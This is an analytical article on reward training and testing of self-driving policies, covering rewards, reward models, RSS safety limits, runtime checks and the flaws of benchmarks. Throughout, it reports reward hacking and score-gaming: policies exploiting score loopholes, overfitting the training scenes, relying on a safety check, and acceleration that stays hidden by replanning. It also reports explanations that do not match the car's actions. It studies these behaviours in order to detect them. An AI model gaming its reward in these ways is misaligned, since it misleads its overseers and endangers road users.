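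In the results that Yang and colleagues collected, DriveDPO scores 90.0 out of 100 on NAVSIM but succeeds in only 31% of its drives on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA with traffic that reacts. AutoVLA, a larger system refined with rewards, scores slightly lower on NAVSIM, at 89.1, but succeeds in 58% of its Bench2Drive drives. A high NAVSIM score therefore doesn't guarantee good closed-loop driving. The systems differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show that rewards work better than preference pairs.

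### Whose judgement it is

Both GRPO and DPO need somebody or something to judge the trajectories.

| Source of judgement | How it enters the training | Whose preferences it carries |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based score, such as the PDMS | A program scores each trajectory | The people who chose the terms and weights, often a benchmark's designers |
| Human raters | People grade or compare trajectories | The raters, and whoever wrote their instructions |
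| Driver takeovers | The car's plan becomes the rejected trajectory and the driver's action the preferred one | The person behind the wheel |
| Vision-language model, which takes in images and text | The model grades trajectories or picks the better of two | Whoever wrote the prompt, and the makers of the model and its training data |
| Learned reward model | A network predicts one of the judgements above | The source of its training labels, plus the network's own errors |

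Scoring driving with fixed rules is cheap and repeatable, but Yang and colleagues point out that such rules often fail to capture whether a lane change was natural or a car gave way at the right moment. Human raters can judge this, but they cost more.

Takeovers come from real roads, so they include situations that nobody thought to simulate. But pedestrians and cyclists can't take over, and drivers do so when the car frightens or annoys them. If the car cuts in front of someone else and the driver doesn't mind, the manoeuvre never becomes a rejected example.

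### Two loopholes in a human score

Waymo's dataset for end-to-end driving includes a metric called the Rater Feedback Score (RFS). For each scene, people graded up to three possible trajectories. The metric compares the policy's planned position with each of these trajectories at 3 and 5 seconds. The plan gets a trajectory's full grade if it is close enough to it, and less the further away it is. The best result among the trajectories is the plan's score. The paths that the human drivers actually took score 8.13 on average.

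Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto and two universities, used the score as a training reward in *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*. Before doing so, they closed two loopholes in the score.

One problem was that the score checks a plan's position only at 3 and 5 seconds, so a plan could swerve at 4 seconds and still get full marks. The version the team used for training checks the position at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 seconds.

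The other was the rule of taking the best match. A policy can learn to aim for whichever highly graded trajectory is easiest to match in the training scenes, and this may not carry over to new ones. The training version instead uses a weighted average over all the graded trajectories. A trajectory with grade y gets a weight proportional to exp(τy), where τ is a constant, so higher grades count for more. The weights depend only on the grades, so the policy can't change them by moving closer to one trajectory.

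If the grades are 9 and 7 and τ is 0.3, the weights are about 0.65 and 0.35. A plan that matches the better trajectory and is far from the other scores 9 under the original rule and 0.65 × 9, or about 5.8, under the new one. A weakness of the new rule is that it can score a compromise above the trajectory that the raters liked best. For example, a plan between the two trajectories that gets three-quarters of each grade would score about 6.2. If the two paths go round opposite sides of an obstacle, a plan down the middle will usually be too far from both to score that high.

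The policy scored 7.70 before this stage. These are the best scores it reached on scenes kept out of training, all measured with the original RFS:

| Score used in training | Best RFS |
|---|---|
| Original | 7.99 |
| Five checks | 7.97 |
| Weighted average, τ = 1 | 8.15 |
| Five checks and weighted average, τ = 1 | 8.13 |
| Five checks and weighted average, τ = 0.3 | 8.21 |

The weighted average seems to have helped, and the extra checks made no visible difference. But the original RFS doesn't measure anything between 3 and 5 seconds, so it couldn't have shown an improvement there.

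Lu and colleagues also had to deal with groups of near-identical trajectories. They drew 128 samples per scene from each of four imitation-trained systems, and even the best sample for each scene, chosen using the grades, scored lower on average than the human driver. They therefore trained their own policy to produce a plan for any of eight manoeuvres, such as turning left, changing lanes or slowing down. Each group in the reward training then contained two plans for every manoeuvre. When all 16 plans came from a single manoeuvre, the best result was 7.99 instead of 8.21, and the scores later declined. In one of those runs, the score kept rising on the training scenes while it fell on new ones, which is a typical sign of reward hacking.

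The team trained on 338 driving sequences and tested on 100. They used the same 100 to pick the best version of each policy, so the peak results are probably a little too high. The drift penalty had a coefficient of only 0.002, but comparing such coefficients across projects is of little use because they depend on the scale of the reward.

### Reasons that match actions

*Alpamayo-R1* describes an NVIDIA policy that writes a short explanation before it plans a path, and is trained with three rewards. For the first, a large reasoning model grades the explanation from 0 to 5 by comparing it with a reference explanation. For the second, software turns the planned path into simple actions such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left" and compares them with the behaviour described in the explanation. This reward is 1 if they agree in both speed and steering, and 0 if they don't or if the software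 can't interpret the text. The third reward covers the path itself, with terms for collisions, jerk and distance from the recorded path.

The team added these rewards one at a time to a small version of the model:

| Training | Average distance from the recorded path | Grade for reasoning | Agreement between reasoning and action | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
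| Reward for reasoning | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Reasoning and agreement | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Reasoning, agreement and safety | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

When the extra training rewarded only the explanations, they improved, but the car followed them less often than before. An engineer reading them to find out why the car had braked would have been misled more often. Rewarding agreement between the explanations and the driving reversed this decline and also brought the car's paths closer to those of human drivers. In one example, the imitation-trained car wrote that it would stop at a stop sign and then move off, but it stopped and never restarted. After the full training, it drove on once the junction was clear.

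Agreement rose to 0.85 partly because the reward uses the same test. Agreement also doesn't prove that the explanation caused the action. A car that slows down for a shadow but writes that it is slowing down for a pedestrian gets a full score for agreement, because the test checks only what the car does. The grade for reasoning is supposed to catch the invented pedestrian. The final row shows that neither reward replaces an explicit one for safety, which cut close encounters by about two-fifths.

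### Reward models learned from data

A simulator can score a trajectory only if it has the positions of everything nearby. A learned reward model estimates that score from camera images, so developers can use the model on unlabelled recordings.

Jiang, Heng and colleagues (2025) trained such a model at Bosch for *IRL-VLA*. "IRL" stands for inverse reinforcement learning, which normally means working out people's goals from their behaviour, but this model learned from a simulator's scores to predict eight of the nine parts of the EPDMS. It therefore reflects the preferences of the benchmark's designers. The team left out the part that measures agreement between successive plans because it needs two simulations per scene.

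They then refined an imitation-trained policy with PPO, a drift penalty and an additional imitation loss with weight w:

| Policy | EPDMS | Progress | Avoiding collisions | Staying on the road | Agreement between successive plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 74.4 | 83.9 | 98.3 | 92.4 | 76.0 |
| Refined, w = 1 | 73.9 | 96.7 | 97.0 | 91.1 | 69.3 |
| Refined, w = 0.5 | 74.9 | 96.2 | 96.9 | 91.3 | 72.4 |
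| Refined, w = 0.1 | 73.4 | 97.3 | 96.7 | 90.2 | 69.8 |

Only one of the three weights beat the team's starting policy, by half a point on a 136-scene test. The components of the score changed much more than the total. Progress rose by 12 points, but the shortfall from a perfect collision score grew from 1.7 to 3.1, and the component that the reward model left out also got worse.

The reward formula may explain some of this. Jiang and colleagues write the reward as a weighted sum of the predicted parts, without the safety gates of the EPDMS, so extra progress can offset a predicted collision.

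In *DriveReward*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) at Tsinghua University and the carmaker Xiaomi built a reward model that also judges things the PDMS leaves out. It takes in a front-camera image and a planned trajectory, writes out its reasoning and gives seven scores. Five scores cover the parts of the PDMS, with labels from a simulator. The sixth is for whether the car follows its navigation command, with labels from a simple rule. The seventh is for legality, with labels from Qwen, a large vision-language model made by Alibaba. Qwen gave 0 for running a red light, 0.5 for crossing a solid line and 1 otherwise. The finished reward model agreed with Qwen's legality labels 97.6% of the time, though some of those labels may be wrong. The reward model was right about collisions only 80.6% of the time.

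The team then refined one imitation-trained policy with three different rewards and tested the results in Bench2Drive. Higher is better in every column:

| Reward | Driving score | Successful drives | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 40.2 | 14.5% | 42.9 |
| PDMS as predicted by the reward model | 51.4 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| PDMS calculated by rules | 55.0 | 25.0% | 14.8 |
| Rule-based PDMS plus learned scores for commands and legality | 57.1 | 27.2% | 11.4 |

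Ranking the four policies by comfort exactly reverses their ranking by driving score, so the unrefined policy is the most comfortable. Chen and colleagues present the learned reward as a good substitute where no rule-based score is available. It achieves about three-quarters of the rule-based reward's gain in driving score, which is respectable given that it had never trained on images from this simulator.

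Comfort fell even though the PDMS includes it. The team say that nearly every trajectory in their data gets full marks for comfort. If that was also true during the reward training, the comfort term gave every trajectory in a group the same score and the policy learned nothing from it, while the other terms pushed the policy towards harder braking and steering. The learned reward, the least accurate of the three, reduced comfort least, perhaps because it changed the policy least.

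### One passenger's preferences

The same methods can tune a policy to one person. Yang and colleagues list Drive My Way, which adapts a policy to an individual's driving habits and to requests in ordinary language. Other projects have derived rewards from passengers' physical reactions, and one used recordings of their brain activity.

People's driving habits are a doubtful guide to how they want to be driven, since people in simulators tended to prefer a gentler ride than their own driving. Their reactions to a ride are closer to what a developer wants to know, but like driving habits, these come only from people inside the car.

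Suppose an owner is often late for work and takes over whenever the car waits behind a cyclist. After a few weeks the car has 50 pairs in which waiting is the rejected trajectory and a close pass is the preferred one. DPO, working as designed, will then make close passes more likely. If each close pass saves the owner ten seconds and raises the cyclist's risk of serious injury from 1 in a million to 4 in a million, the owner gets all of the benefit, while most of the risk falls on the cyclist, even though no cyclist contributed to the pairs.

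A drift penalty limits the damage only crudely, because it measures how far the tuned policy has moved from the original but not in which direction. If the original policy was equally likely to pass 20 cm closer to the cyclist or 20 cm further away, the penalty is the same for a shift towards either.

Developers can separate the preferences that mostly affect the passenger from those that affect other people. Cabin temperature clearly belongs in the first group, and a gentler start at a green light mostly does. The gap to the car in front is harder to classify, since a short gap puts the people in that car at risk and a long one may annoy the driver behind. A developer could set a minimum distance to cyclists and pedestrians that tuning cannot reduce, and let the passenger choose only among trajectories that respect it. An owner who is late for work could then have faster acceleration on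 an empty road, but could not make the car pass a cyclist closer than the minimum.

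## Adding limits that the learned policy cannot override

A reward alone can't guarantee a minimum distance to cyclists, because a penalty makes close passes less likely but doesn't rule them out. Suppose an imitation-trained policy passes cyclists too closely 10% of the time, and further training subtracts 5 points for each close pass. If close and wide passes otherwise earn the same reward and the drift penalty is λ = 0.5, the best policy still passes too closely about 5 times in a million, or about 50 times a year for a fleet that makes ten million passes a year.

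A large enough gain in reward can outweigh any finite penalty. In a scene unlike any in the training data, nobody knows how strongly the penalty will affect the policy's choice.

To exclude an action, engineers need software that blocks it regardless of what the policy has learned. They can remove the action from the set the policy chooses from, or let the policy plan freely and have software check each trajectory before the car follows it. A separate fallback planner can supply another plan if the first one fails the check.

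### Taking harsh manoeuvres out of the action set

PufferDrive is a simulator built on Waymo's recordings. Every tenth of a second, a policy in the simulator picks one of 91 commands, each combining one of 7 accelerations with one of 13 steering rates. The policy can switch from full braking to full throttle in consecutive commands.

In *Comfort by Construction*, Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues (2026) examined how policies use this freedom by training them with simple rewards for things like reaching the goal and avoiding collisions. The policies learned to avoid crashes by braking and steering sharply at the last moment. On far more than a quarter of their steps, they exceeded an "aggressive" comfort limit based on the extremes of observed human driving. In the worst case, the jerk was about 46 times the limit. The low collision rate therefore depended partly on the simulator allowing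 such abrupt maneuvers.

The simplest remedy is to clamp each command to the nearest permitted value, but this works badly at high speed. Sideways acceleration grows with the square of speed, so a car going twice as fast can turn only a quarter as sharply within the same acceleration limit. Suppose the 13 steering commands run from −6 to +6, but only −1 to +1 are permitted at the current speed. Clamping turns the six negative commands into −1 and the six positive ones into +1, leaving the policy with three distinct choices instead of 13, which the researchers call grid collapse.

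Their alternative recalculates the permitted range at every step and spreads all the commands across it. In the example, the 13 commands would run from −1 to +1 in steps of one-sixth. The same command then produces different motion in different situations, so the policy also receives the limits of the range as inputs.

Each version was trained three times and tested on 10,000 recorded scenes. The "Normal" limit is tighter and is based on what seated passengers find comfortable.

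| Permitted actions | Reached the goal | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comfort limit | 98.74% | 0.48% | 0.25% |
| Aggressive limit, clamped | 96.77% | 1.68% | 0.80% |
| Aggressive limit, commands respread | 96.89% | 1.65% | 0.71% |
| Normal limit, clamped | 92.51% | 2.12% | 1.22% |
| Normal limit, commands respread | 92.73% | 2.27% | 1.15% |

Both methods removed nearly all the violations. Respreading the commands kept slightly more cars on the road than clamping did. It made no clear difference to collisions under the aggressive limit, and clamping led to fewer collisions under the normal one. Grid collapse seems to matter less in an average scene than one would expect from the explanation.

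Rothenhäusler and colleagues say that enforcing the limit barely reduces performance. This is fair for the share of cars that reached their goals, but collisions more than tripled. Some of the extra collisions were ones that cars without the limit had avoided only because the simulator allowed maneuvers no real car could make. Harder braking might have prevented others, because the comfort limits are well within what a real car can do. An engineer who wants the car to make emergency stops has to set a looser limit and use the reward to keep ordinary driving gentle.

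The limit alone did not make the car drive gently. With the respread commands, its forward acceleration and braking fell between the normal and aggressive limits in about 74% of steps. The car had little incentive to drive more smoothly than the limit required.

### A formula for the gap to the car in front

Limits on the car's own motion don't stop it from following too closely. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, addressed this with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They work at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. RSS turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas that software can apply to any driving policy. The minimum gap behind another car is

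d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f the speed of the front car. The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes at B. The rear car speeds up at a during its reaction time ρ, then brakes at b until it stops.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s, ρ is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². The gap is

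7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.06 ≈ 25.7 m

If someone assumes that the rear car can brake harder and sets b to 6 m/s² instead, the third term falls from 32 to 21.3 and the gap shrinks to about 15 m, even though the traffic is the same.

The shorter gap is dangerous if that assumption is wrong. In the worst case, a car that follows at 15 m but can brake at only 4 m/s² would hit the stopped car in front at about 9 m/s.

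The longer gap has a drawback too. Suppose another car moves in 20 m ahead at the same speed. The rear car has to brake at 4 m/s² for about a third of a second under the 25.7 m rule, although nobody in front is slowing down, but doesn't have to brake under the 15 m rule.

The gap also depends on the assumption about the front car. If B were infinite, the rear car would have to treat every moving car as if it could stop instantly, and the gap would be almost 40 m. For comparison, the two-second rule that Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety* mentions for human drivers gives 30 m at this speed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulation should set these values because the values determine what every driver may assume about the others.

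When the gap becomes too small, the car may continue for the reaction time, accelerating at no more than a. It must then brake at b or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The researchers prove that a car that always does this never hits the car in front, as long as the car in front doesn't reverse or brake harder than B. If several vehicles are nearby, the software calculates the highest acceleration each one allows and keeps the car's acceleration within the lowest of these limits.

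Other parts of RSS cover cutting in, right of way, places with poor visibility and swerving to avoid a crash. When two cars are heading towards each other, the distance between them must be long enough for both to stop. Suppose a car passes the double-parked van at 5 m/s while another approaches at 10 m/s and can brake at 3 m/s². With the other values as in the first example, the two must stay at least 33 m apart while the first car is on the wrong side of the road. If the oncoming driver needs 1.5 seconds to react, the minimum rises to 53 m. A trajectory check can reject any pass that would bring the cars closer than the minimum.

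### How companies pair a learned driver with a second system

Mobileye combines learned components with RSS, which covers core safety principles that "don't need to be learned", according to Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025). General Motors applies limits directly to planned trajectories, covering physics, drivable space and safety margins, as Agarwal (2026) explains in *Compound AI*. Agarwal, who directs the company's onboard autonomy work, considers such limits insufficient around a purely end-to-end network, because the network remains hard to inspect and validate. General Motors therefore also trains its network to output a map and the tracks of other road users. A trajectory check can use these to calculate a following distance, which it can't do from a planned path alone.

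NVIDIA runs two complete systems side by side in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, a Level 2 car. An end-to-end network does the core driving, and a conventional safety system adds redundancy and sets limits. TechDefused's *Nvidia at CES autonomous driving full stack push and Vera Rubin* reports that a "policy and safety evaluator" decides which of the two is active at any moment. NVIDIA's own descriptions are less specific about how the car switches.

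Waymo calls its separate validation layer a "hard backstop" and says that it tests the Driver's plans against physical limits and traffic law. The layer itself uses AI techniques such as reinforcement learning, which may help with judgements that a fixed formula handles badly, such as whether a cyclist is about to turn. However, a learned check can also make mistakes, and its limits are not set out in a formula that people can read, as they are in RSS. It is also unclear how independent the layer is from the Driver. If both learned from the same recordings, both could misjudge the same unusual scene.

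Rejecting a plan is useful only if the car has a better one. In a supervised car, the fallback can be the person behind the wheel. The NVIDIA safety report describes a system that hands control to the driver when, for example, heavy rain affects the sensors, and brings the car to a safe stop if it detects significant danger. A driverless car needs its own fallback, and no single manoeuvre is always safe. Stopping in the lane is usually fine on a quiet street but dangerous on a motorway, and pulling over after a collision can injure somebody trapped under the car.

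### What outsiders can verify

RSS is the easiest of these limits to examine, because Mobileye has published the formulas. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a paper by outside researchers, translates the rules for following and braking into a form that a theorem-proving program can check, and proves that they prevent collisions. It also derives Python code from the model, in a way that preserves the proof, to test the rules in simulation.

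This verifies the rule but not any particular car that uses it. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* goes further, claiming that a car with RSS "will never cause an accident", whatever its driving policy. This holds only if the car detects everything relevant, its brakes work as assumed and other road users stay within the assumed limits. Someone on the road could measure the gaps a car leaves, but couldn't tell whether they resulted from the learned policy or the limit.

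Independent assessors have access to more, but much of what they certify is how a company works. Mobileye (2026) says that in March 2026 TÜV SÜD, a German certification body, recommended its safety management system for Level 4 vehicles. *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework* (Topan, Anand and colleagues) reports that TÜV Rheinland, another such body, assessed the safety management planning and testing strategy for NVIDIA's Level 4 system. These audits can catch a company that has no sound method for finding faults, but they don't tell the public how often a check intervenes, how often it fails to intervene when it should, or how well the learned policy would drive without it.

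### When the check gets the scene wrong

Even a correct formula fails if the car doesn't detect the vehicle in front. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat such sensing errors separately from planning errors, and propose that at least two independent systems should be able to detect every object. If each system misses something dangerous in one hour out of 30,000, and their failures are unrelated, both miss it in about one hour out of a billion. But some failures are related. For example, thick spray from a lorry can obscure a camera and a lidar at the same time.

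The opposite error is to detect something that isn't there. An emergency braking system may then stop the car for no reason, which engineers call a ghost brake. Topan and colleagues give an illustrative target of one ghost brake per 10,000 hours for Level 2 cars at high speed. At that rate, 100,000 cars that each drove 300 hours a year at such speeds would have 3,000 ghost brakes a year, and each time the driver behind might not be able to stop in time. Engineers can make the check less sensitive, but it will then miss more real dangers.

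### A policy that leans on its check

Developers also have to decide whether the check should be active during training. If it replaces every unsafe plan with a safe one, and the reward depends only on what the car then does, an unsafe plan gets the same reward as the safe plan that replaced it. Training then doesn't discourage the policy from producing unsafe plans. The policy might even learn to propose the fastest plan every time, with the check slowing the car down.

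This can make the car more dangerous. If the check misses one unsafe plan in 100, a policy that makes an unsafe plan once in 1,000 hours gets one through every 100,000 hours. If the policy has come to rely on the check and makes an unsafe plan every hour, one gets through every 100 hours. The closest evidence of such reliance is in *Comfort by Construction*, where some cars spent most of their time close to the limit, but that limit was on comfort and could hardly ever fail.

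If engineers train the policy without the check, however, an intervention on the road can put the car in a situation the policy has never encountered, such as crawling along in fast traffic after braking suddenly. The policy's next plan may then be worse than the one the check rejected.

A reasonable compromise is to train with the check active and subtract a few points from the policy's score each time the check intervenes. The policy then learns to continue driving after an intervention, while the penalty discourages further ones. Developers can also test the finished policy in simulation with the check switched off and count how often it breaks the limit.

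## Testing whether the trained car does what was intended

Counting how often a policy breaks a written limit is fairly easy, but judging whether it drives well in general is harder. For years, researchers mostly judged driving quality by comparing the policy's plans with what recorded drivers had done. These open-loop tests are easy to run and repeat, but a policy can do well in them without being able to drive.

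### Planning without cameras

The most common test of this kind used nuScenes, a public set of about 1,000 recorded scenes, mainly from Boston and Singapore. Researchers measured the average distance between the planned path and the recorded one over the next three seconds, and how often the planned path would have hit something.

Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, gave a small network 21 numbers covering the car's recent positions and headings, its speed and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. The network had no camera or lidar data, yet its plans were on average 0.29 m from the recorded paths, compared with 0.37 m for VAD, a leading camera-based system. The small network's collision rate was slightly higher, at 0.19% compared with 0.14%, a difference of two or three samples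 out of 4,819.

The inputs gave away part of the answer. The recent positions came from a human driver, and the command depended on where that driver went in the next three seconds. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, removed the recent positions and got much the same result. They also added a measure of their own, which was how often the planned path crossed the edge of the road:

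| Planner | Uses cameras | Distance from recording | Collisions | Crossed the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Yes | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | Yes | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| Small network | No | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| Straight on at the current speed | No | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

The network without cameras matched the best systems on the two usual measures. The new measure showed a difference between them, although only a modest one for VAD. When Li and colleagues fed VAD blank images, it could no longer detect anything, but its plans barely changed. When they set its speed input to 100 m/s, its plans became absurd. The car drives straight in 73.9% of the nuScenes data, so a planner can usually score well by continuing what the car is already doing, much like the policies with the copycat problem.

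*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) defends open-loop tests by arguing that they still separate good planners from bad ones on turns. That is a good reason to test on turns, but even on turns, the car never has to deal with the results of its own errors in an open-loop test.

### Accurate predictions and bad driving

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, tested the same planners in open loop and closed loop in the nuPlan simulator. The open-loop score measures how closely a plan matches the human driver's path over eight seconds. The closed-loop score combines safety, progress and comfort in a 15-second drive among cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). Both scores run from 0 to 100.

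| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open, a small network that knows only the car's motion and the middle of its lane | 86 | 54 |
| GC-PGP, learned | 83 | 55 |
| Urban Driver, learned | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN, learned | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed, rule-based | 42 | 92 |
| IDM, rule-based | 38 | 77 |

The planners that best predicted the human's path were among the worst at driving. In one scene, IDM took a different lane from the human and drove along it safely, which lowered its open-loop score. PDM-Open took the human's lane, but its small errors built up until it left the road. When the researchers cut IDM's maximum acceleration from 1 m/s² to 0.1 m/s², its open-loop score rose from 38 to 48, but its closed-loop score fell from 77 to 54.

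They then built a planner that scored well on both, with 84 and 92. It drives like PDM-Closed, and a network adjusts only the part of the plan more than two seconds ahead. The simulator's controller doesn't use that part, so the network improves the prediction without affecting the driving. An early version won the 2023 nuPlan competition.

### What newer benchmarks changed

NAVSIM's score, PDMS, no longer measures distance from a recording. But the first version of the benchmark lets the policy plan only once, among replayed traffic. In the second version, other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), according to *Driving on Memory* (2026), and the policy also plans from artificial views of where it might be a few seconds later. Bench2Drive goes further by having the policy drive continuously on each of 220 short routes.

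A simulated car's score can change considerably depending on whether the surrounding traffic is replayed or reacts to it. Dauner and colleagues made the car repeat a human driver's recorded movements exactly. It scored 94 when the other vehicles also repeated their recorded movements, and 80 when they reacted as IDM cars. The car drove the same way both times, but in the second test its driving no longer fitted the traffic around it.

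Besides DriveDPO and AutoVLA, the survey by Yang and colleagues lists only one refined policy, EvaDrive, with results for both the first version of NAVSIM and Bench2Drive:

| Policy | NAVSIM PDMS | Bench2Drive driving score | Successful drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvaDrive | 94.9 | 65.0 | 40% |
| DriveDPO | 90.0 | 62.0 | 31% |
| AutoVLA | 89.1 | 78.8 | 58% |

EvaDrive's PDMS is slightly higher than the 94.8 that *Driving on Registers* (2026) lists for recorded human drivers, but EvaDrive failed about 60% of its Bench2Drive drives.

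Three policies are too few to show that NAVSIM is uninformative, and a larger comparison suggests otherwise. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for eight systems in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* They found a rank correlation of 0.90 between PDMS and the Bench2Drive driving score, where 1 means that the systems rank in the same order on both. They found no reliable relationship between plain distance from the recording and the driving score among seven systems.

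The main exception was SafeDrive, which came third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. It had the best collision score of the eight, and Wang and colleagues attribute its drop in rank to its caution, because Bench2Drive can penalise slow driving. This explanation is doubtful because the two systems that overtook it, VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, had made less progress than SafeDrive on NAVSIM, and the version of the driving score used in this comparison mostly leaves out the penalty for slowness.

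The two sets of results are compatible if large differences in PDMS carry over to closed-loop driving and small ones don't. Wang and colleagues' systems range from 83.4 to 93.5, while 18 of the survey's 21 refined policies with a PDMS fall between 89.1 and 91.7. A one-point gap in that range could mean one more crash in every 100 scenes, or slightly slower driving in all of them. EponaV2 and SpanVLA score 90.4 and 90.3, but they score 52.0 and 40.1 on a harder set of NAVSIM scenes. EPDMS scores may not all be comparable, since *DriveFuture* (2026) notes that researchers calculated some before a correction to the official software and others after.

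### Faults in a closed-loop test

Closed-loop benchmarks can mislead too. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, examined the software that turns a policy's plan into steering in Bench2Drive. It often ignores the plan and steers towards the next point on the route instead, in some scenarios more than half the time. They switched this off and repeated a ten-route test:

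| Policy | Driving score with the help | Driving score without it |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 53.4 | 19.8 |
| VAD | 52.4 | 52.5 |
| Constant 5 m/s, no sensors | 48.6 | Not tested |

UniAD's successful drives fell from three in ten to none. The last policy steers towards the route without responding to anything around it, yet it scored within five points of both learned systems. Ten routes is a small sample, but a drop as large as UniAD's is hard to attribute to chance.

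The benchmark's comfort score has a different fault, which is that a car can raise its score by standing still. The score divides each drive into one-second pieces and counts the share in which the car stays within limits on acceleration, jerk and turning. A car that exceeds these limits in each of its first 20 seconds and then gets stuck for 80 scores 80%, while a car that keeps moving and exceeds them in 30 seconds out of 100 scores 70%. Across eight systems, the comfort score had a correlation of 0.97 with time spent standing still. The correlation fell to 0.06 when the researchers corrected several calculation errors and measured comfort per metre driven.

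This weakens one of the results from reward training. Chen and colleagues' refined policies may have lost comfort points in Bench2Drive because they braked and steered more harshly, or because they spent less time stuck.

### When training uses the test score

Many developers now use PDMS as a training reward and then report PDMS as the result. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) compared policies before and after this kind of training on measures that PDMS omits or barely reflects. One policy, ReCogDrive-2B, gained 4.2 points of PDMS on a scale from 0 to 100, but its score for keeping to the correct direction of travel fell by 1.3 points and its lane-keeping score fell by 5.8.

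PDMS gives no weight to the direction of travel. To confirm this, the researchers built 42 pairs of trajectories that were alike in every scored respect, but one of each pair went the wrong way along a lane for an average of 8.8 m. The average difference in PDMS, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.00002. The comfort term does count, but only 0.14% of the plans failed it, so it seldom distinguishes a smooth plan from a fairly rough one.

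The simulator's controller also hides differences, because it follows the plan only approximately, as a real car would, and so smooths out a jagged one. The researchers therefore ran closed-loop tests of the policies both with the controller and with the car moving exactly as planned. The policies made a new plan every half second.

| Policy | PDMS with controller, before and after reward training | PDMS with exact movement, before and after |
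|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.58 → 0.80 | 0.69 → 0.45 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.70 → 0.83 | 0.79 → 0.40 |
| NoRD | 0.46 → 0.65 | 0.52 → 0.67 |

Reward training helped the first two policies in one test and hurt them in the other. The second test isn't more realistic than the first, because no real car moves exactly as planned. But a gain that depends so heavily on the controller may not carry over to a real car's steering and brakes.

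Qwen-Drive's plans show how this can happen. Suppose a car is moving at 10 m/s and plans to hold that speed for half a second, then slow to 9 m/s. Half a second later, it makes a new plan to speed up to 11 m/s and then slow down. If this continues, the car keeps getting faster even though every plan includes a slowdown, because it replaces each plan before reaching that part. With exact movement, 83% of the plans after reward training included such a slowdown, but in 196 of 287 scenes, every new plan set a higher speed than the previous plan had set for the same moment. Before reward training, this happened in one scene.

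NoRD improved in both tests and on most of the other measures, so training on a score doesn't always make unscored behaviour worse. It started from a much lower score and so had more obvious faults to correct. It also chooses from a fixed set of trajectories taken from human driving, which probably limits how strange its plans can become.

### A test procedure

A developer could test a refined policy in this order:

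1. **Report each component of the score, along with the raw quantities.** Give peak braking in m/s² as well as the share of plans that passed the comfort test. Check what caused each gain. NoRD's progress score rose although its plans became slower and shorter, because PDMS gives no credit for progress to a plan that crashes or leaves the road, and fewer of its plans now did so.
2. **Keep at least one measure that nobody has used as a reward or to choose between versions.** For a policy trained on PDMS, this could be the distance driven in the wrong direction. Human grades such as Waymo's Rater Feedback Score also work, as long as nobody has trained on them.
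3. **Vary the other traffic.** Run the same scenes with replayed vehicles, IDM cars, copies of the policy and some reckless drivers. Change the controller too, and include a policy that ignores its sensors. If that policy scores nearly as well as the real one, the scenes are too easy or the software is helping.
4. **Review violations by hand and classify their causes.** The policy may have driven badly, the reward may have a loophole, or the test may define a violation differently from the reward, as with most of the red-light violations in the Tartu study. A random sample of 100 is enough for a rough picture. If 16 of them are loopholes, the true share is probably between about 9% and 23%.
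5. **Change one objective and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted.** Write the prediction down first. Doubling the penalty for rolling through stop signs should produce more full stops at empty junctions and leave the gap to cyclists unchanged. If the car stops more often only when somebody is crossing, it is still not responding to the sign. Repeat the training several times with each penalty, because two runs with the same reward can differ by several points.

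The fifth step takes the most resources because every change requires new training runs. It is also the only step that directly tests whether an objective has the effect its designers intended.

### Waymo's Critic

Engineers can't review all of a large fleet's driving by hand. Waymo says that its Critic examines millions of road miles a week and tens of billions in simulation, so engineers can focus on the most complex cases.

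When a company uses its own Critic to grade its own Driver, the danger is greatest if both miss the same things. Suppose 1% of trips contain a fault. Half of the faults are harsh braking, of which the Critic catches 95%, and half are badly timed merges, of which it catches 5%, so it flags 0.5% of trips. Engineers train the Driver on the flagged trips until the harsh braking is gone, but the merges don't improve because so few are flagged. The Critic now flags 0.025% of trips, which makes the driving look 20 times better, although the number of faults has only halved.

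To detect this, people can grade a random sample of the trips that the Critic passed. Waymo's description of the Critic doesn't give its error rates, so outsiders can't tell how large the problem is. They can still judge the Driver by its crashes, which happen whether or not the Critic would have flagged the driving.

### How many miles are enough

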